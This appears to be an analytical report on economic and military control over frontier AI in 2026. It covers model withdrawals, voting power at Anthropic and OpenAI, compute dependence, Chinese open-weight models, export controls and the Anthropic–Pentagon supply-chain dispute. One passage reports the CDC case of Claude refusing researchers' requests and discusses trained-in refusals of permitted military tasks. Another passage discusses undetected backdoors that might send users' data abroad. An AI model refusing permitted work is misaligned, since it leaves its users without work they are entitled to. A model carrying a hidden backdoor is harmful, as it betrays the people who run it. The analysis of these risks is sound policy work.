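Here D is the number of days the withdrawal lasts, R is the number of days the customer needs to switch to a substitute, v is the daily loss without a model, and q is the daily loss with the substitute. Customers went without Anthropic's Fable 5 for about 19 days in June 2026. A firm that lost $10,000 a day without a model and $1,000 a day with a substitute would have lost $46,000 if it could switch in three days, and $190,000 if it could not switch. Many firms had a substitute available, because the government's order did not affect Anthropic's other models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

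Rough answers to the four questions differ a great deal between types of actor:

| Actor | What it can stop | Speed | Cost to itself | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed model | Any customer's use of its models | Hours | Lost sales and trust | Hours to weeks, if a rival's model is good enough |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Updates and future releases | At the next release | Fewer users | Nothing to replace at first |
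| Cloud owner | Whatever runs in its data centres | Hours, unless a contract forbids it | Lost rent | Weeks to months |
| Chip supplier | New deliveries | Months | Lost sales | Months to years |
| Government | Whatever its laws let it forbid | Hours to years | Lost exports, court cases | Depends on foreign suppliers |

A customer who loses access to one American developer can switch to another. If the US government stopped all of them from selling their models, the best substitutes would be Chinese models that are six or seven months behind. Something like this happened on a small scale in late June, when the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 overlapped, though older American models remained on sale.

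### Votes and ownership

A company's managers normally decide whether to withdraw a model. They answer to a board of directors, which shareholders usually elect. Share ownership is an imperfect measure of control over the company, however, because a shareholder's power to affect the outcome of a vote does not rise in proportion to the number of votes they hold.

Suppose A and B each hold 49 per cent of the votes, C holds 2 per cent, and a proposal needs a majority. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, B with C, and all three together. In each pair both members are decisive, since the coalition loses if either leaves. In the group of three nobody is decisive, because any two can win without the other. That makes six decisive positions, two for each holder. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, is each holder's share of them:

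βᵢ = dᵢ / Σdⱼ

where dᵢ is the number of winning coalitions in which holder i is decisive. All three holders score one third, although A has more than 24 times as many votes as C.

The count behind the index is closely related to Dahl's measure of power, M. If A and B each vote by tossing a coin, a proposal passes with probability 0.75 when C votes for it and 0.25 when C votes against it. C's M is the difference between these probabilities, 0.5, and A and B each have the same M as C.

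Anthropic's 2026 filing for its stock-market listing deliberately separates votes from ownership. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the company's seven founders control Founder LLC, which holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The Class A shares on sale to the public have the other 49.9 per cent. Founder LLC's Banzhaf index is therefore 100 per cent, and an investor who bought every Class A share would score zero. If Founder LLC had only 49.9 per cent and two outside investors had 49.9 and 0.2 per cent, all three would have equal power.

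Founder LLC decides how to vote by a majority of the seven founders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Each founder is decisive in 20 four-member coalitions, so each has one seventh of the voting power, or 14.3 per cent. This assumes that the founders vote independently. If two of them always voted alike, as the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei might, the pair would have 33.3 per cent of the power instead of 28.6 per cent.

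A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and removes a majority of Anthropic's directors, so the founders' majority does not extend to most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. If the directors elected by the trust vote together, they win every board decision that needs a simple majority. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust would have to rely on its directors to do so, and replace them if they refused. Issuing new shares reduces neither the trust's powers nor the founders' 50.1 per cent.

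Who controls Anthropic thus depends on the decision. The founders can block a merger that needs shareholders' approval, but the board oversees the managers who release and withdraw models, so the trust has more formal power over commercial use. The founders still have influence that no vote count captures. The trust's majority exempts Anthropic from a stock-exchange requirement for an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

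OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds most of the formal power over the company. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. If each block had voted its shares as one, any two would have made a majority, so each would have had one third of the power. But the foundation also received the right to appoint the directors of the business, so it controlled the board with about a quarter of the equity. The foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model.

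For measuring control, OpenAI's foundation matters more than Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) considers that status more important. The foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic's status only obliges its directors to weigh the public good against profit.

A formal vote can also be reversed under pressure. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and had the votes to do so. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts how Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's own staff campaigned against the decision, and Altman returned within five days. The board passed the first two parts of the test because it could act, and could do so quickly. It failed the part on the consequences of acting, because the company could not do without the staff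 and investors who opposed the decision. Anthropic's general counsel assured investors that the same could not happen there, but no share structure can stop employees from leaving or make a supplier provide more compute.

### Developers as tenants

Anthropic's strategic business partners generally receive shares without votes on general matters. Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic, have influence because they also supply it with compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

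One Amazon campus in Indiana, Project Rainier, provided Anthropic with about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or some 42 per cent of Epoch AI's central estimate of Anthropic's total. Losing it would have forced Anthropic to ration its models or stop much of its research. Replacing it would have taken weeks or months even with the chips already bought. CoreWeave said in 2025 that it needed about three months after hardware was delivered to start earning income from it, and later cut that to weeks. Finding the chips could take longer, since supply was so tight in the first months of 2026 that rental prices rose by about 30 per cent.

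A cloud owner that cuts off a developer loses income. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, up to $15 billion a year for the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX could lose up to $41 million in rent for each day without Anthropic. A cloud owner is therefore more likely to use its position to get a better price, or to serve its own laboratory first when capacity is short, than to cut a developer off. Developers also limit the risk by using several suppliers. OpenAI added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026.

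Chip suppliers' control takes effect more slowly, because Nvidia cannot recall a chip it has delivered. But the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace a developer that received no new chips for a year would lose two thirds of its share. Anthropic could partly protect itself against a refusal by Nvidia because it also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, but a refusal by TSMC would be much harder to get around.

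### What customers depend on

A developer can change the terms of use without withdrawing a model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it store their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and admitted that this hurt its relations with customers. A business that had promised its own clients not to store their data had to renegotiate that promise or use another model.

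Developers' power over prices is weaker, at least for routine work. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many everyday tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An AI investor told Axios that open-source models would eventually handle 95 per cent of businesses' queries. The investor has money at stake, but the forecast fits the way firms already use cheap models for summaries and customer service and expensive ones for the hardest problems. A developer can raise prices on the hard problems for as long as rivals cannot solve them.

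Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Kimi K3 came within three points of the best closed American model on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026. But the cost of moving applications between models still slows customers who want to switch. Firms that regularly run part of their work on a second supplier's model pay that cost in advance and have a much shorter R.

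### What a developer keeps after releasing the weights

The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies or raise their price, but it can set legal conditions on their use through the licence. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba restricted two versions of its Qwen 2.5 model to research, and that DeepSeek limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. The licences the two companies adopted in 2025 for Qwen3 and DeepSeek R1 instead allow almost any use and modification. A developer that grants such a licence gives up nearly all its control over the released version.

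A model's developer still controls updates and future models. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot cannot take K2.5 back, but it could keep the next Kimi closed. If it did, Cursor would lose nothing at first but would fall further behind every month. If progress continued at its recent pace, a firm that stayed on today's best Chinese model for a year would end up 18 or 19 months behind the American frontier, though it would have that year to find another base model.

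Popularity is a poor measure of a developer's control over open models, but better evidence of its influence over what other people build. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than American developers' 15.8 per cent. In September 2025, 63 per cent of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones.

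Firms without enough chips of their own still depend on whoever runs the model for them. Airbnb said it used its Chinese models only through approved American service providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Those providers and the US government have more power to interrupt Airbnb's use of the models than Alibaba does.

### American firms and Chinese models

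On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

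The committees examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several Chinese model families, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main model on Kimi. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), all three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. At the extreme, American models can cost 30 times more per token, but the committees did not work out what it costs a firm to run an open model itself. In August, 60 per cent of the tokens in American requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

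The committees give much less evidence that the models are dangerous than that they are being used. They warn that the risks grow as the models become more capable, and that ordinary security tests may miss problems. Uren replies that this is true of any AI system. Officials fear hidden backdoors that could send users' data to China, but nobody has produced solid evidence of one, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. The lack of evidence is only limited reassurance if tests can miss backdoors. However, a model running on a firm's own servers can't send data anywhere unless the software around it gives it a connection. Firms can also take precautions, as DoorDash does by treating all the model's output as untrusted and checking that nobody has tampered with the model files.

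Political bias is easier to demonstrate. DeepSeek V4 Flash refused sensitive questions about China or gave answers favourable to Beijing. When the American company CTGT trained a new model on its outputs, the new model did not show the same censorship. This was one experiment by a company that sells customised models, and it is weak evidence about firms that use DeepSeek's model unmodified. The bias hardly matters for sorting refund requests, but it could matter for a bank that asks the model about Chinese property companies.

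CNAS (2026) argues more broadly that wide adoption of Chinese models creates dependence and gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage. That leverage is small for now by the stop-and-replace test, because Beijing can't stop a copy already in America, and a firm that lost access to future versions could immediately buy an American model at a higher price. The leverage would grow if cheap Chinese models drove American alternatives off the market, which is a reason to support those alternatives. The committees propose supporting them with public compute and shared testing facilities.

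The security claim justifies keeping the models out of power-grid controls and secret government work, where one undetected flaw could do great harm, but not removing them from ordinary businesses. Replacing them with closed American models would also leave firms more exposed to a withdrawal like the one that affected Fable 5's customers in June. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the chairmen themselves had recognised in July that firms wanted alternatives to a small number of closed suppliers.

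Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor has told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, bought Cursor in August. Unlike Airbnb and DoorDash, Cursor therefore has a substitute within its own corporate group and a commercial reason to use it.

A general ban on Chinese AI would be hard to enforce because the weights are already on many computers. It could also violate the constitutional protection of free speech, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. He and another analyst quoted by Outlook India suggest that the government use its power as a customer to discourage its suppliers from using Chinese AI.

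### Export controls on chips and models

The US government began restricting China's purchases of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines that make them, in October 2022. These controls take effect slowly because they do not affect chips that China already has. They cost American suppliers sales and encouraged Chinese developers to use less computing power, for instance with "mixture of experts" designs that use only a small part of the model for each token.

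They have nevertheless limited the size of Chinese models' training runs. The largest have used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), which is a fifth of the 10²⁶ that several American rules have used as a threshold for the most powerful models. Replacing the missing chips will take China years, because Huawei can produce so few. The November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad can take effect much faster, because the owner of a data centre can end a customer's access within hours.

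The US government can also use the threat of a restriction to change a developer's behaviour. *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave selected government partners wider early access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government lifted its controls on them. A presidential order that month had invited developers to offer the government new models for up to 30 days before their release to trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, but a developer whose best model has just been restricted for 19 days has a strong reason to take part.

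China published its own draft controls on 16 October 2026. They cover 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Developers would need a licence to export the weights or unpublished core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. By 20 October, no Chinese model had met the training threshold, but four had met the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. The top-ten condition is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any successful model.

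Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that China's draft export controls would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that running a covered model abroad would count as an export. This could affect developers that sell through American clouds. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler procedures such as automatic licences. A consultant quoted in The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026) says an export control is not usually a ban.

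In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities later forced the two companies to reverse the deal. The draft would also require a licence for any company sale that gives a foreign owner control of a listed technology, even if the company moved abroad first.

Beijing could use these rules to stop future releases of open weights, the only part of the open-model market it can still close. That would hurt Chinese developers, who have won users abroad by releasing models for free, and it would go against Xi Jinping's public encouragement of open source in July. The automatic licences suggest that the government mainly wants the option to stop releases. Exporters already have to register transfers of the listed technologies while the list is in draft, which will show officials what they could stop. The exemption for published technology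 gives Chinese developers a reason to release their largest models before the final rules take effect.

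## Who controls military use

Anthropic can cut a bank off from Claude within hours, because the bank's requests go to servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. It can't do that to a copy of Claude on a classified military network. Control over military use is divided between four separate powers:

- A developer can set terms for the use of its model, or refuse to supply it.
- An armed force can choose its suppliers and exclude those it doesn't want.
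- A government can sometimes compel a company to supply something.
- A commander can approve or forbid a particular use, such as one air strike.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested the first two powers, and the government threatened to use the third. Two courts examined the dispute, so there is far more public evidence about it than there usually is about military contracts.

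### From "any lawful use" to the ban

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

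That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to all suppliers. His AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. It also called for systems whose parts the military could replace quickly, and for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

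Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions on military use. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if Amodei refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase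 them out. Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began on 28 February.

The formal designation is dated 3 March. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received such a designation before under these laws, which Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage. Negotiations continued the next day, when Emil Michael, the under secretary handling them, emailed Amodei new contract wording and told him that the two sides were very close. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days.

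### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws differ:

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit (appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
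| Last act on the law's list | To "otherwise subvert" a system | To "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Hostile motive required | Yes | No |
| Punishment for speech | Yes | No, a contract dispute |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a company that criticised them in public. She noted that Anthropic had kept its two restrictions for years without trouble, and that the threat of a designation came only after the disagreement was reported in the press. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

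The appeals court in Washington had refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. In September the majority held that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude simply by training it not to perform certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that, on this reading, the law applies to what a supplier does to its product, regardless of why. The majority did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no hostile motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

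Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deceptive acts like the others in its list, which include sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority's reading is so broad that, as National Law Review points out, it could cover any software company able to send updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

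Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

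### Could Claude have refused during an operation?

The Pentagon's strongest argument concerns reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). This could happen if Anthropic interfered with the model during an operation, or if the model refused because of its earlier training.

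Once a Claude model is on a military system, Anthropic can't see the requests, change the model or shut it down. To alter its behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before use. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). By the stop-and-replace test, a closed model on a classified network is much like an open-weight one, because the developer controls only future versions.

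A refusal trained into the model is a more serious possibility, since it can happen without anyone intervening. The government's example came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some researchers' requests in 2025. But the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. There is no public example of Claude Gov refusing a military task.

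Testing can reduce the risk that a model will refuse a request, but not remove it. If a model completes n test requests without a refusal, its true refusal rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. After 1,000 tests without a refusal, the rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, and higher for requests unlike those tested. This is a good reason to keep a second model ready, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

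The Pentagon also feared that Anthropic wanted some of commanders' authority. According to Michael, the company's leaders proposed at a December 2025 meeting that officers could call the company for permission when they needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. If his account is right, the objection is reasonable, because a commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone during a battle. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operations. In the second incident the government cited, an Anthropic executive asked a software supplier about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

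Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by conceding that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude if it was dissatisfied. The majority replied that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation as much as the supply-risk label, and that Hegseth could choose to stop using Claude altogether rather than review its uses system by system.

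Seventeen former national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, asked the full court on 20 October to reconsider. According to MeriTalk, they argued that Hegseth announced the decision first and found reasons afterwards, since the formal determination came four days after his post. They also warned that no developer can promise to release its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, and that the country would lose access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

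Both sides are partly right. The worry about refusals is a reason to replace a supplier whose terms don't suit the military, but a much weaker reason to label that supplier a security threat, especially as the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war for months afterwards.

Officials' accounts of what Anthropic refused still differ from the court record. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. The undisputed record in California lists only the two restrictions. Michael may have meant the stricter commercial terms that apply to weapons makers who buy Claude as ordinary customers.

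### How dependent the Pentagon was

The dispute allows several measurements that military secrecy usually prevents.

Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026, which gives a score of 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of market concentration, the maximum. By June the Pentagon was installing models from OpenAI and Google there. The actual shares of use are secret, but the index would be 5,000 if those two companies had equal shares, and 3,333 if xAI's Grok were an equal third.

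**Ease of replacement.** Claude was also built into other software. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that Maven, a targeting and intelligence platform, used many prompts and workflows written with Anthropic's coding tool. A contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

**Time to replace.** The switch was quicker than that but slower than ordered:

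| Date (2026) | Progress |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth allows up to six months |
| June | Michael puts the transition at about two thirds complete |
| 11 September | Officials expect all classified work to leave Claude by October |
| October | The Pentagon confirms that it has stopped using Claude |

The June figure comes from MeriTalk and the September one from Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael had an interest in making the transition look easy, and it isn't clear whether he was counting systems, users or tasks. At the pace he described, the Pentagon would have finished between mid-July and early September. It took until October, more than seven months in all, so the last third of the transition was slower.

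This is probably because the Pentagon left the hardest cases until the end. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, citing the BBC, reports that staff were still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering a week before the confirmation. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, blamed the delay on Claude's deep integration with Maven.

The military's seven-month replacement time is much longer than the hours or weeks that most businesses need. The military avoided most of the damage because it kept Claude while it installed alternatives. Losing Claude suddenly on 27 February, the day before the war began, would have done far more damage.

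**Replacement terms.** The Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI during the dispute. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano) describes the Pentagon's plan to put Grok on classified and unclassified networks. Under Hegseth's January strategy, the contracts should all include the "any lawful use" wording, but the full texts are not public. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's customer.

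Even an "any lawful use" contract limits the military to what the law and the Pentagon's own rules allow. But a secretary of war can rewrite the Pentagon's rules, whereas a supplier's restriction stays until the supplier agrees to remove it. The commander's power is a separate matter. Fox News reported that the military maintained that humans made the final decisions in the Iran war, and changing the supplier does not alter who makes them.

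Nobody has published a comparison of Claude and its replacements on the same military work, so it's unclear how much capability the military lost by switching. In March, some staff went back to using Microsoft Excel to search large datasets, a task Claude had done for them. An IT contractor told Military Times that Claude was the best model available and that Grok often gave different answers to the same question. These are opinions from a few anonymous people, and all the models have since improved.

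The loss of Mythos matters less than it may seem. The National Security Agency reportedly began using it in April, after the designation, and the BBC's sources said Pentagon staff used it throughout the dispute. OpenAI's newest models are also very strong at cyber operations. In November, Michael ruled out using Claude for "war activities" and supply chain work, which leaves room for other uses.

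**Cost of refusing.** Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. It went on to earn about $17 billion in the third quarter alone, and the appeals court noted that its reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin had suspended the full ban by late March, so these figures don't show what it would have cost. But they suggest that a developer with enough commercial customers can afford to lose a military one.

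It is still unclear how widely the ban applies. Steptoe said on 19 October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. But defence contractors have been asked to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, and some may drop Claude completely because they can't tell whether an accounting tool counts as part of a military contract.

### Exclusion is not compulsion

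The Pentagon showed that it could do without Anthropic, but it did not get Claude without the two restrictions, as it had first asked. Hegseth applied heavy pressure, and Anthropic kept its terms. One attempt isn't enough to estimate Dahl's probabilities, but it is evidence that the government's power on this point was limited.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 might have changed the result. It lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. It is much less clear that the government could use the act to make a developer abandon contract terms, and even less clear that it could order a developer to retrain a model to do things the developer considers unsafe. Hegseth never used the act against Anthropic, so the dispute provides no evidence of how a court would rule or whether the company's engineers would cooperate.

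Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon during the phase-out, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. But Amodei had already offered to help with a transition. If Anthropic would have done the same without the order, the order was not an exercise of power in Dahl's sense.

The agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI are also weak evidence of compulsion. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the concerns it had raised. The three companies may have accepted the Pentagon's terms because they wanted the business, because they had seen what happened to Anthropic, or both.

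The American government has so far found it easier to forbid a use of AI than to force a company to provide one. In June, it got Fable 5 taken offline within hours of an order. In February, it failed to get two clauses removed from a contract, despite a deadline, a threat of compulsion and an attack from the president.

### China's power over its companies

China's government has stronger formal powers of compulsion. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources once it has ordered a mobilisation. A Chinese developer would also have little hope of winning a court case against the military, whereas Anthropic won one against the US military in August.

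China's military-civil fusion policy brings companies' technology to the PLA through contracts and subsidies as well as commands. The best public evidence on the contracts is *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), in which McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University examined 2,857 notices of AI-related military contracts awarded in 2023 and 2024. The suppliers that won the most contracts were state-owned defence groups and their institutes. But nearly three quarters of the 338 suppliers they analysed were newer kinds of vendor that reported no state ownership, and most of those had been founded since 2010.

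The PLA buys AI from many private companies, but companies that bid for contracts do so voluntarily. Most of these suppliers are small specialists, so the study provides little evidence about the half-dozen developers near the frontier.

The evidence is thinner for those developers. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related organisations. The official represented a rival government, and the count is ambiguous because the weights of DeepSeek's model are public. A military unit that asks a contractor to install the model has to name it in the procurement notice, but doesn't need DeepSeek's help.

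There is no well-documented case of a leading Chinese developer refusing the PLA. The companies may be obeying the state, they may want the business, or they may be bargaining in private while censors keep any disputes out of the news. These explanations imply very different amounts of state power. If a company willingly serves the PLA for profit, it cooperates fully without the state ever having to compel it. The companies also have a reason to avoid military work, since visible ties to the military can bring American sanctions and deter foreign customers.

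A Chinese company would probably find it much harder to refuse openly than Anthropic did. There is no basis for quantifying the difference, or for assuming that the PLA can already use the best version of every Chinese model.

### A military hospital with its own copy

An armed force that runs an open-weight model on its own computers hardly needs the power to compel the model's developer. In March 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command had approved the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 model to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The hospital said it would store and process all data on local servers.

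The hospital's use of R1 is far removed from weapons, but it shows how little control developers keep over their models. The 70-billion-parameter version of R1 is an American model, Meta's Llama, that DeepSeek trained further on outputs from its own model. Neither company can switch off the hospital's copy or see what doctors ask it. Licences also do little to prevent military use. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers connected with the PLA had already built a military chatbot on an earlier Llama, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

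An armed force that runs a downloaded model still depends on the developer for anything not included in the download, such as unreleased models and engineers who can adapt a model to secret data. It also needs its own chips and staff. But it no longer has to worry about a supplier's terms, and its own chain of command decides each use.

The United States could also rely on open-weight models, but these are mostly Chinese and months behind the newest models, which Hegseth's strategy requires. For now, an American commander who wants the most capable model has to get it from a company that can refuse to supply it.

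## When economic and military power coincide and when they diverge

Economic and military power over frontier AI can diverge among companies while coinciding among countries, so any comparison has to specify whether it covers companies or countries. The companies that supply frontier models to armed forces also sell them to businesses, but Anthropic, which has the highest reported revenue of any frontier developer, is not on the Pentagon's classified networks. Among countries, the United States both leads in sales and has the best-documented military use.

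### Overlap and rank correlation

Overlap is the sum, over all actors, of the smaller of each actor's two shares:

O = Σ min(eᵢ, mᵢ)

Here eᵢ is actor i's share of the economic total and mᵢ its share of the military total. The result is 100 per cent when the two distributions are the same and zero when no actor is active in both domains. Take three invented firms from one country:

| Firm | Share of commercial market | Share of military use | Smaller share |
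|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| **Overlap** | | | **50%** |

For military use to match the commercial market, half of it would have to move to A, with 30 percentage points coming from B and 20 from C. The firms all belong to one country, which has 100 per cent of both totals, so the overlap between countries is 100 per cent.

Merging actors either raises the overlap or leaves it unchanged, because one member's surplus can offset another's deficit. A table of states therefore always shows at least as much overlap as a table of their firms, even if no government has any influence over its firms.

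B and C split military use 3:2, the same ratio as their commercial sales, so the mismatch is entirely due to A's absence. Whenever an armed force excludes one supplier and the others keep their relative sizes, the overlap between commercial and military shares equals 100 per cent minus the excluded firm's commercial share.

Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the shares and compares only the order. Spearman's version is

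ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between an actor's two ranks and n is the number of actors. It runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). Firm A ranks first and third, B second and first, and C third and second. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. That is very weak evidence with only three firms, since half of all possible orders would give −0.5 or −1.

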